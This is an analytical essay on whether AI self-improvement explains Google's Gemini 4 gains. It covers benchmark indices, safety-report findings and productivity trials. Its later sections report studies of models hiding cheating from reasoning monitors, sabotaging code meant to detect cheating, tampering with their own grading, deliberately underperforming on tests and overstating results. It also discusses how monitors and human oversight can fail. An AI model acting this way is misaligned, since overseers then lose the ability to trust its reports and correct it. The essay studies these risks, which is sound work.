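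Google could narrow the range by publishing how much computing power it used to train Gemini 3.1 Pro and Argon. Researchers could then estimate how much improvement to expect from scale alone. Any further improvement would have to come from better data, better methods or longer reasoning, and AI may have helped with some of these.

### The reply open to Google

Google could accept all these explanations and still say that AI improved each step, from pre-training to fixing whatever was delaying the release. AI could also explain how Google turned one base model into four products so quickly.

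Some evidence for this comes from before the handover. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% in 2025. In July 2026, Pichai said a Chrome team using Antigravity was on track to do two years of work in three months by having models reorganise its code. That was a forecast about browser software, and such a large saving may be unusual, but it shows that Google's engineers were handing big jobs to AI before Argon came out.

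Argon also came out sooner than 9to5Google expected. In July, the site predicted from Google's past schedule that Gemini 4 would arrive in November or December, according to IT之家's *谷歌CEO皮查伊证实Gemini 4已投入训练，有望年底发布* (2026). Developers got Argon on 13 October, about three to eleven weeks earlier. AI help could explain the difference, but so could extra chips or a decision to stop working on Gemini 3.5 Pro.

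This reply is weak because AI could help with every step and still be a minor cause. Suppose Google used four times as much computing power for Gemini 4 as for the previous generation, and AI-written code got 10% more out of each chip. Google would then have 4.4 times as much useful computing power, compared with four times without the AI-written code and 1.1 times without the extra chips. AI would have to make each chip four times as productive to contribute as much as the extra chips did.

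## How large the gains were

How much credit AI deserves for Google's gains depends partly on how large they were. Google started from a weak position. Its best model in early September, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked tenth on Artificial Analysis' overall index, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, posted "gemini who?" after a new Meta model overtook all of Google's. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among labs by best model on 4 September, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.AI, but Carbon ranked first less than eight weeks later.

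The move from seventh to first doesn't show how large the gain was, because ranks don't measure how far apart the models are. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that only three points separated the top three models on the index in mid-July.

### How the indices work

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In version 5.0.1, four areas each count for a quarter of that score, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

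| Area | Tests and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, long business projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, office software (5%); GDP.pdf, long documents (5%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%); CritPt, research-level physics (10%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience, factual recall (15%); HLE-Diamond, difficult questions (10%) |

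The firm runs the tests itself under the same conditions for every model, so its scores are easier to compare than those from companies' own test setups. But some tests are small. CritPt has only 40 problems, so solving one more adds 0.25 points to the index.

Another testing company, Vals AI, publishes the Vals Index, which also averages scores on professional tasks. When the index launched, those tasks came from finance, law and coding.

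The research group Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index differently, so that it can compare models that took different tests. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows a curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fits these values to all the scores it has, so it can compare a model that scored 90% on an easy test with one that scored 40% on a hard test on the same scale. When Epoch introduced the index in 2025, it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch can add harder tests without resetting the scale, so the index suits comparisons over several years.

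Artificial Analysis' scores are comparable only within one version of its Intelligence Index. Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium effort scored 57 when it came out, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). By early November, the same model at the same effort scored 30, according to the firm's *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Gemini 3.8 Flash (Medium)*. The score fell because the firm had switched to harder tests. Raschka warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that a difference in scores between versions can come from the tests as well as the models.

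A new version of a benchmark can also change how models rank. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tied in September, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), but Google's table, which uses version 5.0, puts Fable 5.1 eight points behind Astra.

### The overall scores

Google DeepMind published these scores from both firms with its launches of Carbon and Neon.

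| Model | Artificial Analysis | Version | Vals Index v2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 5.0 | 69.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5.0 | 70.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 5.0 | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 5.0 | 70.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49 | 5.0 | no score |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | 5.0.1 | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 5.0.1 | 70.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 5.0.1 | 66.1% |

Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on Artificial Analysis' index but only 1.2 points higher on Vals'. Argon was seven points behind GPT-6 Astra on the first index but four points ahead on the second. A company whose work resembles the Vals tasks might hardly have noticed the change from Argon to Carbon.

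Neon scores one point higher than Carbon, which scores 60 on version 5.0.1. The gain looks like two points if Carbon's score from a different version is used. Artificial Analysis (2026) called it "a small Intelligence gain".

More thinking may explain part of the nine-point gain. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores for Astra from 43 at the lowest effort to 57 at the highest. At high effort, Astra wrote about 40% more tokens than at medium and scored three points higher. Carbon wrote a third more tokens than Argon in paddo's coding test. If extra tokens help Carbon about as much as they help Astra, they account for two or three of the nine points, and most of the rest probably comes from a better model.

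### The step up from earlier Gemini models

Comparing Argon with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's previous large model, would be most useful, but the two have no scores on the same version. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* lists a score of 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in late October, apparently on version 4.3.

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 30 at medium effort on what appears to be version 5.0 of the index. Argon scored 20 points higher, at 50, but probably ran at high effort. High effort added two points to 3.8 Flash's score on the old index, so the gap at equal effort is probably 15 to 20 points.

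That comparison favors Argon, since Flash models are built to be small and cheap. But 3.8 Flash was also Google's best model on the index in September, ahead of the larger 3.1 Pro, so Argon's lead over 3.1 Pro is probably at least as big. That lead over a model announced just over seven months earlier is the best evidence that Gemini 4 was a big step for Google.

Google's models had already been improving quickly over the summer. On the older index, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 52 in July and 3.7 Flash scored 56 in August, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash, with high reasoning, reached 59 on 2 September, a gain of seven points in six weeks. However, it used 30% more output tokens than 3.7 Flash and cost about 40% more per task.

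The leading models were also improving. The best score rose from about 60 in mid-July to 63 in early August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first, though some of that rise came from a change in grading. The day after Gemini 3.8 Flash came out, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored six points higher than its July predecessor. A gain of several points in two months was therefore not unusual in 2026.

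### How long Google led

Carbon took first place on 28 October, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and by 17 November Artificial Analysis ranked it first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Neon entered in third place on 18 November.

Fable 5.2 came out one day before Carbon's general release. If Fable 5.2 ranked first on the index immediately, Carbon held first place only while Google was limiting access to selected cyber defenders.

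Google had also been at or near the top earlier in the year. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on six of the index's ten tests in February and cost less than half as much to run as rival models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Franzen's headline for Carbon described Google as "retaking" first place. The recovery looked more dramatic because Google had been falling behind for seven months.

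### Guessing on unknown facts

Gemini 4's clearest advantage was that it rarely guessed. Most tests score both a wrong answer and no answer as zero, which encourages models to guess. Artificial Analysis (2025) built AA-Omniscience to penalise guessing. The current version has 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and models must answer from memory.

The firm's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly:

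rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Argon a rate of 4% and Carbon a rate of 11%, both at high effort. The firm's announcements in October and November gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort. High is the top setting for Argon and Carbon, but effort levels from different companies may not represent the same amount of thinking.

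A rate of 50% does not mean that half of Opus 5.5's answers were wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which was 54 for Carbon and 48 for Opus 5.5. Together, the two figures give the approximate results for every 100 questions:

| | Carbon (high) | Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59 | 65 |
| Wrong | 5 | 17 |
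| Partly correct or not attempted | 37 | 17 |

The columns don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding. Opus 5.5 gave more correct answers than Carbon, but also more than three times as many wrong ones. Carbon would often be the safer choice for a lawyer checking a point quickly.

A model could get a perfect 0% by refusing every question, so a low rate doesn't show that a model knows a lot. Argon's net score was outside the top three, so it was at most 46. With a guessing rate of 4%, Argon must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. So although Carbon had a higher rate, it gave at least ten more correct answers per 100 questions and only about three more wrong ones. The test also doesn't measure how often a model makes things up when it can search the web or writes a long report from documents.

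Carbon probably took first place from Opus 5.5 in October because it guessed less often. The guessing rate counts for 5% of the overall index. Carbon earned about 4.5 points for its 11% rate and Opus 5.5 earned 2.5. That two-point difference was larger than Carbon's one-point overall lead.

### Where independent tests disagree with Google

Argon ranked first on 12 of the 18 benchmarks in Google's launch charts. On Artificial Analysis' index, which uses the same nine tests for every model, it was well behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Google chose the benchmarks in its charts, so the independent index is the better guide to Argon's overall position.

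In paddo's coding test, by contrast, Carbon did barely better than Argon, and both beat Claude Fable 5.2, which Artificial Analysis ranks above them. The test is too small to refute the index, but it shows that a nine-point gain may make little difference to a particular job.

Most of the customers Google quotes on its product page describe Gemini 4 as level with the best models, and several put it "at the frontier" or among the top models in their own tests. Exceptions include the computer-vision company Roboflow, which ranked Argon first at detecting objects in images. Few of the comments describe a clear lead, even though Google had reason to choose the most flattering ones.

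### A leap or a catch-up

Epoch's index is the best of the three for judging whether Google broke the industry's trend. Epoch AI reported in September that the highest score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174; the previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169. So any Gemini 4 model that Epoch had scored by then scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September.

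The record rose faster than usual that autumn. At 14 points a year, it would have risen about 2.6 points in the 67 days between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, but it rose five. One jump is weak evidence of a lasting change, though GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2 a week later. If progress at the frontier did speed up, the evidence comes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

On this evidence, Google mostly caught up. Gemini 4 was a big improvement on Google's earlier models, but it raised the industry's best score on Artificial Analysis' index by only a point and held the lead for about two weeks. Catching up tends to be easier than leading, because rivals have already shown what is possible. Google's known weakness, coding by agents, also weighed heavily on its score because agents and coding made up 58% of the index during the summer, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting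 site.

Anthropic and OpenAI had reached similar scores first, which weakens the case that something specific to Google caused the gains. This doesn't refute Kavukcuoglu, since AI could have helped Google catch up.

### Why launch dates don't measure research speed

Google announced Carbon 28 days after Argon, with a gain of nine points, and Neon 21 days after Carbon, with a gain of one point. Those gains work out to about 117 points a year, on an index with a maximum of 100, and then about 17 points a year. This 85% drop does not measure a change in the speed of Google's research, because the time between announcements is not the time it took to make each model.

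The same mistake is easier to see across companies. In July, SpaceXAI, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot all released frontier models within eight days. Dividing eight days by four models doesn't give the time it takes to build one, because the companies had been working at the same time. Google's teams also work in parallel, so the time between its launches doesn't show how long each model took to build.

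A better measure would compare Google's best model at two dates many months apart, on the same version of an index and with similar spending per task. The closest available comparison, between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Argon, suggests a gain of at least 15 to 20 points in just over seven months, or roughly 2 to 2.7 points a month. That is far slower than the nine-point gain in the four weeks between Argon and Carbon.

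## How much of AI research the models can do

AI can only have caused much of Gemini 4's improvement if it did, or sped up, much of the research behind it. Google studied this question shortly before Kavukcuoglu's interview with the Financial Times, and its findings are hard to reconcile with what he said there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and that some components of this work are becoming automated but people remain involved.

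"End-to-end" means the whole path from an idea to a finished model. To try a new way of choosing training data, for example, a team has to propose the method, write the code, test it on small models, interpret the results and decide whether to risk it on a large run. If this takes six weeks and an agent does two days of coding in an hour, the agent has automated almost all of the coding but saved less than 5% of the time.

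AI writes most of Google's production code, but people still guide or contribute to about 88% of changes.

Outsiders can't easily check the first finding because most of the evidence is inside Google. The report's sections on weapons, hacking and manipulation each have a heading for independent outside testing, but its section on machine-learning research does not.

### How Google tested earlier models

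In November 2025, Google judged its models' research ability largely by a benchmark called RE-Bench. Wijk and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published it in 2024. It has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering. In one, Optimize LLM Foundry, the agent gets a script that trains a language model and has to make it run faster without changing the result. In another, Scaling Law Experiment, the agent runs small experiments to predict the best settings for a run too large to try.

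For the human baseline, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting program, and 1 means matching a strong reference solution. About a quarter of the experts' attempts reached 1. The best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the agents. The experts gained more from extra time, which matters because real research projects last for months.

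Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro did better than the Gemini 2.5 models, especially on the two tasks above. But its overall score was "substantially below the alert threshold", the level at which Google examines more closely whether a model is nearing a critical capability level. Google concluded that the model had reached neither of the two critical capability levels for machine-learning research.

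In its February 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google reported an average score of 1.27 for the model, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On Optimize LLM Foundry, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, half the 94 seconds that the human reference solution took. Google still placed the model below the alert threshold, so the company had apparently set that threshold well above the reference solutions.

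By early 2026, a Gemini model could beat a strong human solution on short, well-defined research tasks. Yet in October, with a much stronger model, Google found no significant acceleration of its research as a whole. Success on RE-Bench is therefore poor evidence that a model speeds up a laboratory. RE-Bench tasks, like AlphaEvolve's problems, have a clear goal and a score, which many research decisions lack.

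Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company use more direct evidence, its own progress at speeding up research. When assessing hacking risks, Google has to account for attackers who may try harder than its testers to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. But it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does, so it should be among the first to notice if Gemini can speed up that research.

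### The two thresholds and Kavukcuoglu's claim

Version 3.1 of the framework, published in April 2026, has critical capability levels for models that can "substantially accelerate or automate AI development", according to the newsletter summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The table paraphrases version 3, from September 2025, which defined acceleration and automation as separate levels.

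| Threshold | What would meet it | Kavukcuoglu's statements | Google's October findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Using the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Self-improvement was a major factor in the gains and contributed to the faster releases | No significant end-to-end acceleration |
| Automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The lab is still some way from full recursive self-improvement | Some components are becoming automated, with people still involved |

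The entries in the automation row agree. Kavukcuoglu's remark, which Schock reported four days before the Financial Times interview, is consistent with the safety report, because a model that needs people to guide most of its code changes cannot replace a whole research team.

The acceleration row is harder to reconcile. If AI makes progress s times as fast as it would otherwise have been, AI's share of the resulting gain is:

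share = 1 − 1/s

| Speed of progress compared with no AI help | Share of the gain due to AI |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 9% |
| 1.25 times | 20% |
| 1.5 times | 33% |
| 2 times | 50% |

Google's and Kavukcuoglu's statements can both be true of the same research only if the speed-up falls within a narrow range, perhaps around 1.2 times, and only if Google sets a high bar for "significant" and Kavukcuoglu a low one for "major". At 1.1 times, Google could fairly call the acceleration insignificant, but AI would account for only 9% of the progress, which is hardly a major factor. At 1.5 times, AI would account for a third of the progress, but few people would call a 50% speed-up insignificant.

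The safety report and the interview could also describe different periods, since the report came out in October and the interview covered all four models. Agents may have helped much more with Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon than with Argon. But the largest gain, 15 to 20 points on Artificial Analysis' index, came with Argon. If Google's research had not sped up significantly by the time it assessed Argon, AI probably didn't cause most of that gain.

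AI help may also have offset a slowdown from other causes. Good ideas may be getting harder to find, and Google lost several senior researchers in 2026. If progress would otherwise have slowed by a fifth and AI brought it back to the usual rate, AI would have been a major factor even though progress was no faster than before. Google has not published figures that would show whether this happened.

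The two statements also had different audiences. Kavukcuoglu's claim would appeal to investors, but the same conclusion in a safety report could create obligations for Google. If a model reaches one of the research thresholds, Google can keep developing it but has to consider tighter security for its parameters. Google also has to judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model or using it for high-risk work inside the company. Neither statement is neutral evidence, although the safety report is more specific about what Google assessed.

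The October verdict doesn't automatically apply to the later models. Google's framework requires a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. Google repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if the change could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risks.

### Outside tests of research ability

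Epoch AI gave models a harder task than those in RE-Bench. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had not seen the human method. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

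For example, if the human method raised a score from 50 to 60, GPT-5.6 Sol's method would have raised it to 51.5 and Claude Fable 5's to 50.2. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. In a lab, a researcher who believed such a write-up might waste a large training run on a method that barely works.

Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method. Their results are weak evidence about whether models can invent methods, since recalling an idea and getting it to work is a different skill from thinking of it. The study also covers only one research problem, and a model that fails at it could still find a useful method elsewhere, especially if a lab ran thousands of attempts and needed only a few to succeed.

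In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues separated engineering from judgement. They gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers, so the agents couldn't look them up. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The original researchers may also have favoured their own approach, though they knew the problems better than anyone else. The agents' combination of good engineering and poor research fits Google's finding that it has automated only parts of the process.

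Epoch also tested whether AI could do its own staff's jobs and concluded "not yet". Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six models 11 realistic tasks from the organisation's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles.

Neither Epoch's training-method study nor the one by Kirgis and colleagues tested a Gemini 4 model. Mantell and Stewart report that Argon scored 166 on Epoch's capabilities index, the same as the later Claude Fable 5.1, so it would probably have done better than Claude Fable 5. But an index of general ability can't predict whether a model will invent a training method. The developer paddo tested Carbon and Argon on ordinary programming changes, where someone had already decided what the software should do.

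Older models are relevant to judging how Google made Gemini 4 because most AI help with Argon had to come from Gemini 3 or unreleased models. Google's public models still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's in early September. If Claude Fable 5 could recover only 2% of one human invention, Gemini 3 models are unlikely to have invented the main methods behind Argon. They could still have written code, tuned settings and sped up chips, as AlphaEvolve did in 2025.

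### Measured speed-ups and reported ones

People who use AI tend to misjudge how much time it saves them. Becker, Rush, Barnes and Rein of METR showed this in 2025 with a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI.

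Before the tasks, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The tools in that trial are now very old, and the programmers were experts in their own code, where AI has less to add. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but neither result was clearly different from zero.

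METR also found that many programmers kept tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the real savings were probably larger than the measured ones. The much stronger agents of late 2026 are difficult to measure in the same way, since few programmers will agree to work without them.

Google ran a similar trial on its own staff before agents became common. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis and colleagues randomly gave some of 96 engineers access to three AI features for one complex programming task. The engineers with AI took about 21% less time, though the estimate was very uncertain.

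Users' own estimates are far higher. In a survey for Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its technical staff estimated that AI made them roughly four times as productive. Anthropic judged that its overall research progress had sped up by much less, partly because research also depends on computing power. The staff were using much better models than METR's programmers had, so some of the difference is probably real. But the first METR trial is a good reason to distrust such estimates, including any that Google's researchers may have given Kavukcuoglu.

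### Why faster work doesn't mean equally fast progress

Even a large and accurately measured speed-up shrinks when it covers only part of the work. Computer engineers call the rule Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose AI makes 60% of a 100-day project three times faster. That part falls from 60 days to 20, while the other 40 days stay the same. The whole project now takes 60 days, so it goes 100 / 60 = 1.67 times faster.

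| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share goes 2 times faster | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 2.50 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

If AI makes 60% of the work three times faster, the overall speed-up is 1.67. Making that 60% ten times faster raises the overall speed-up to 2.17, while extending the threefold speed-up to 90% of the work raises it to 2.50. A lab that already has very fast coding agents therefore gains more by using AI for other work than by making the agents faster.

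Time spent checking the AI's work reduces the speed-up. If people in the first example spend an extra ten days reviewing the agents' work, the project takes 70 days and the speed-up falls from 1.67 to 1.43. Review is likely to take substantial time at Google, where many code changes still need human help.

The same formula shows how much AI would have to help for Kavukcuoglu to be right. If AI affects 60% of the work, a time saving of 18% on that work, as METR measured among its returning programmers, would make the whole project only 1.12 times faster. AI would then account for about 11% of the gains. To account for a third, it would have to make that 60% of the work 2.25 times faster. That seems possible with the agents of autumn 2026, but it is far beyond what the controlled trials found with earlier tools.

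A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found a similar bottleneck in other sciences. As Hall describes it in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, researchers used AI a great deal, but it helped less in the laboratory. For example, a biologist can analyse data faster with AI but still has to wait for cells to grow.

In AI research, the closest equivalent is waiting for a training run. Faster coding doesn't shorten the run, and if every team produces experiments twice as quickly, the queue for the same chips may just get longer. But AI can shorten this wait, unlike the wait for cells to grow, by making the training code more efficient or stopping unpromising experiments early. Google's decision to let agents manage some of its computing power could therefore matter more than the amount of code they write.

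Amdahl's law also assumes that a lab does the same work as before, only faster. Researchers may instead use the time they save on coding to try ideas they would previously have dropped, and so find a better method without finishing any sooner. Such a gain would appear in the next model's scores but not in a trial that measures minutes per task.

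## Human oversight and the risks of self-improvement

Even a little AI help can be dangerous if nobody checks it properly. An agent that saves Google only a few days on the next Gemini model could still corrupt that model's training data or misreport a safety test. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that Google would not completely give up human oversight. He said AI far more capable than people could otherwise get out of control, according to 观点新媒体.

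That promise of human oversight could mean that a researcher approves every experiment before it starts or only reads a weekly summary. Faisal points out that Kavukcuoglu's podcast interview leaves unclear which experiments the agents may run, what approvals they need, and how often people review their work.

### Google's safeguards

Google says it tests models before release, monitors their reasoning and actions, and keeps risky tests in sealed environments. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October, the day of Argon's general release.

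Testing before release lets Google find dangerous abilities while it can still add safeguards or hold the model back. Google also faced political pressure to do this testing. גינזבורג (2026) reported in *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור* that Google announced Argon two days after President Trump gathered AI executives to sign a joint safety agreement.

A sealed environment is a computer system cut off from real networks and data. An agent that breaks the rules there can do little damage as long as the system stays cut off. Agents that help build the next Gemini need real code and chips, so Google can't seal them off completely.

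Monitoring covers some of that gap. A second program, often another AI model, reads what the agent does and alerts a person or stops the agent if something looks wrong. Google's safety report on Argon puts monitoring under "AI control", a term for safeguards that should work even if the model has harmful aims.

Kavukcuoglu especially emphasized reading the agents' reasoning. According to Faisal, he said Google does not reward the agents' written reasoning during training, so that people can see what an agent intends before it acts. A model trained to write innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions while behaving just as badly.

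In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that could see only its actions caught 60%. When the researchers penalised suspicious reasoning, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

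Written reasoning can also be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models test questions with hints to the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. But in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that hiding reasoning is much harder on tasks the model can't solve without writing it out. Sabotaging a research project is probably such a task, which supports Google's approach. All three studies used older models, and newer ones may be able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

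People also have to keep up with the alerts. Suppose agents run 10,000 experiments a month and misbehave in ten of them. A monitor catches nine of the ten but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless experiments. Staff have about 109 alerts to check, nine of them real, and one case goes undetected. If the agents run ten times as many experiments, staff have about 1,090 alerts to check and ten cases go undetected. Google would need more reviewers or a better monitor to keep the same level of oversight.

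### Biological and cyber risk

After testing Argon, Google could not rule out that the model had reached critical capability levels for biological and cyber risk. The level for biological weapons describes a model that could help people with modest resources cause severe harm. Eleven months earlier, Google had concluded that Gemini 3 Pro reached none of the critical levels.

"Could not rule out" is a weaker claim than "reached". Google can test whether a model answers difficult questions about biology, but it can't safely test whether a real attacker would succeed with the model's help. When the results are unclear, a cautious developer adds safeguards as if the model had reached the level, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

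The finding means Google has to show that its guardrails work. They hardly matter while a model is clearly too weak to help an attacker, but safety depends on them once it might be strong enough. Google says it trains Argon to refuse dangerous requests, blocks some requests and answers during use, and closes the accounts of users who abuse the model. It also tested how well these safeguards hold up against people who try to get around them.

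Someone who stole the model's parameters could remove its guardrails. For models that reach a critical level for misuse, the latest version of Google's framework recommends stronger security, including background checks on staff with sensitive access and round-the-clock monitoring for intruders, according to the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The post's author works at GovAI, which researches AI governance.

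The 217-page report has about a page each on outside testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation risks. Google's assessment of whether people could lose control of the model, the risk most relevant to self-improvement, takes up about 11 pages but has no separate section on outside testing.

The value of outside testing also depends on who does it. When Google released Gemini 3, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google had not named its testers. He argued that known testers could at least confirm Google's basic facts on the day of release, even if their full reports took longer.

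Models can also make the tests less reliable. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly to look less dangerous than it is. The Argon report includes a section on this in its assessment of biological, chemical and nuclear risks. If a developer can't rule out deliberate failure, a low score is weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Misbehaviour in training

The safety report also describes misbehaviour during training, including attempts by the model to change how it was graded. Google assessed these attempts together with other cheating, "specification gaming" (getting a good score without doing what the developer wanted), and overreach (going beyond the task).

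Cheating in training matters more than a single bad answer because reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat cheating that got a high score.

The habit can also spread to other kinds of behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about how to cheat and trained it on programming tasks where cheating was possible. After it had learned to cheat, they asked it to help write code to detect cheating. In 12% of cases, it tried to weaken that code, although nobody had trained it to.

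Argon would not necessarily do the same. The researchers chose tasks that made cheating easy and found that changing the instructions during training prevented most of the wider harm. But their results are a good reason to take it seriously when a model that might work on its own successors tries to interfere with grading.

Suppose a model writes practice problems for the next one and grades the answers. If it gives high marks to programs that only look correct, the next model learns to write such programs. That model may then grade the answers of the one after it. People could miss the problem for several generations, because each model would get good marks from the one before.

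A model may pass on traits through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls, had it write lists of numbers, and then trained a second model on those lists. The second model chose the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned animals. Other traits, including harmful ones, spread the same way.

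The effect appeared only when both models started from the same or a very similar base model. The Gemini 4 models may meet that condition, since Carbon and Neon both appear to descend from Argon. If Google trained either of them on an earlier model's answers, filtering out bad answers might not be enough, and Google would also need to test the new model's behaviour directly.

Any developer who builds a new version of a model on an old one can carry over its faults, even without self-improvement. AI help adds a risk because the same model might produce the training data, analyse the experiments and monitor the other agents, so one fault could affect both the work and the checks on it. Using a different model as the monitor would help, especially one from another family.

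Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) similarly warned in January that self-improvement makes errors, misuse and unintended consequences much harder to contain.

### Safety documents for the later models

Argon is the only Gemini 4 model known to have a full safety report. On 23 November, five days after Neon came out, the only Gemini 4 card on Google DeepMind's list of model cards was Argon's. The list was probably out of date, because its newest entry was from 5 November, before the general release of the other three models. Carbon and Neon do have cards, since paddo and 박 quoted from them. Coverage of Hydrogen does not mention a card.

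| Model | Known safety documents | Reasons for a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Argon | Full report and model card | First model of a new generation |
| Carbon | Model card | Scored 12.8 points higher than Argon on ExploitGym |
| Hydrogen | None on the November list | Available free to everyone, and Google's launch table had no security tests |
| Neon | Model card | Scored 6.3 points higher than Argon on ExploitGym and had no early period for defenders |

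Google DeepMind says that its safety reports contain the full results of its tests and that the cards summarise them, so a card is a poor substitute for a report.

Google has tended to publish one long document per generation. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report "once per model family's release". This is reasonable when the later models are smaller or only slightly different, but it works less well for Gemini 4, because Carbon came out after Argon and was stronger, especially at security work.

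Google's framework calls for a new assessment when a stronger version could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk, and Carbon seems likely to meet that test. Google could not rule out that Argon had reached a critical level for hacking, and Carbon was better at identifying which flaws an attacker could use. Google may have done a new assessment without publishing it, or decided that the safeguards built for Argon were also strong enough for Carbon.

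The framework also leaves Google to judge its own work. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises several of the April changes but criticises the governance section for omitting who can block a release and what happens when teams disagree. Google may bring in outside experts "as needed", with no rule about when. The oversight pledge offers little protection if a reviewer who sees a problem can't stop the work.

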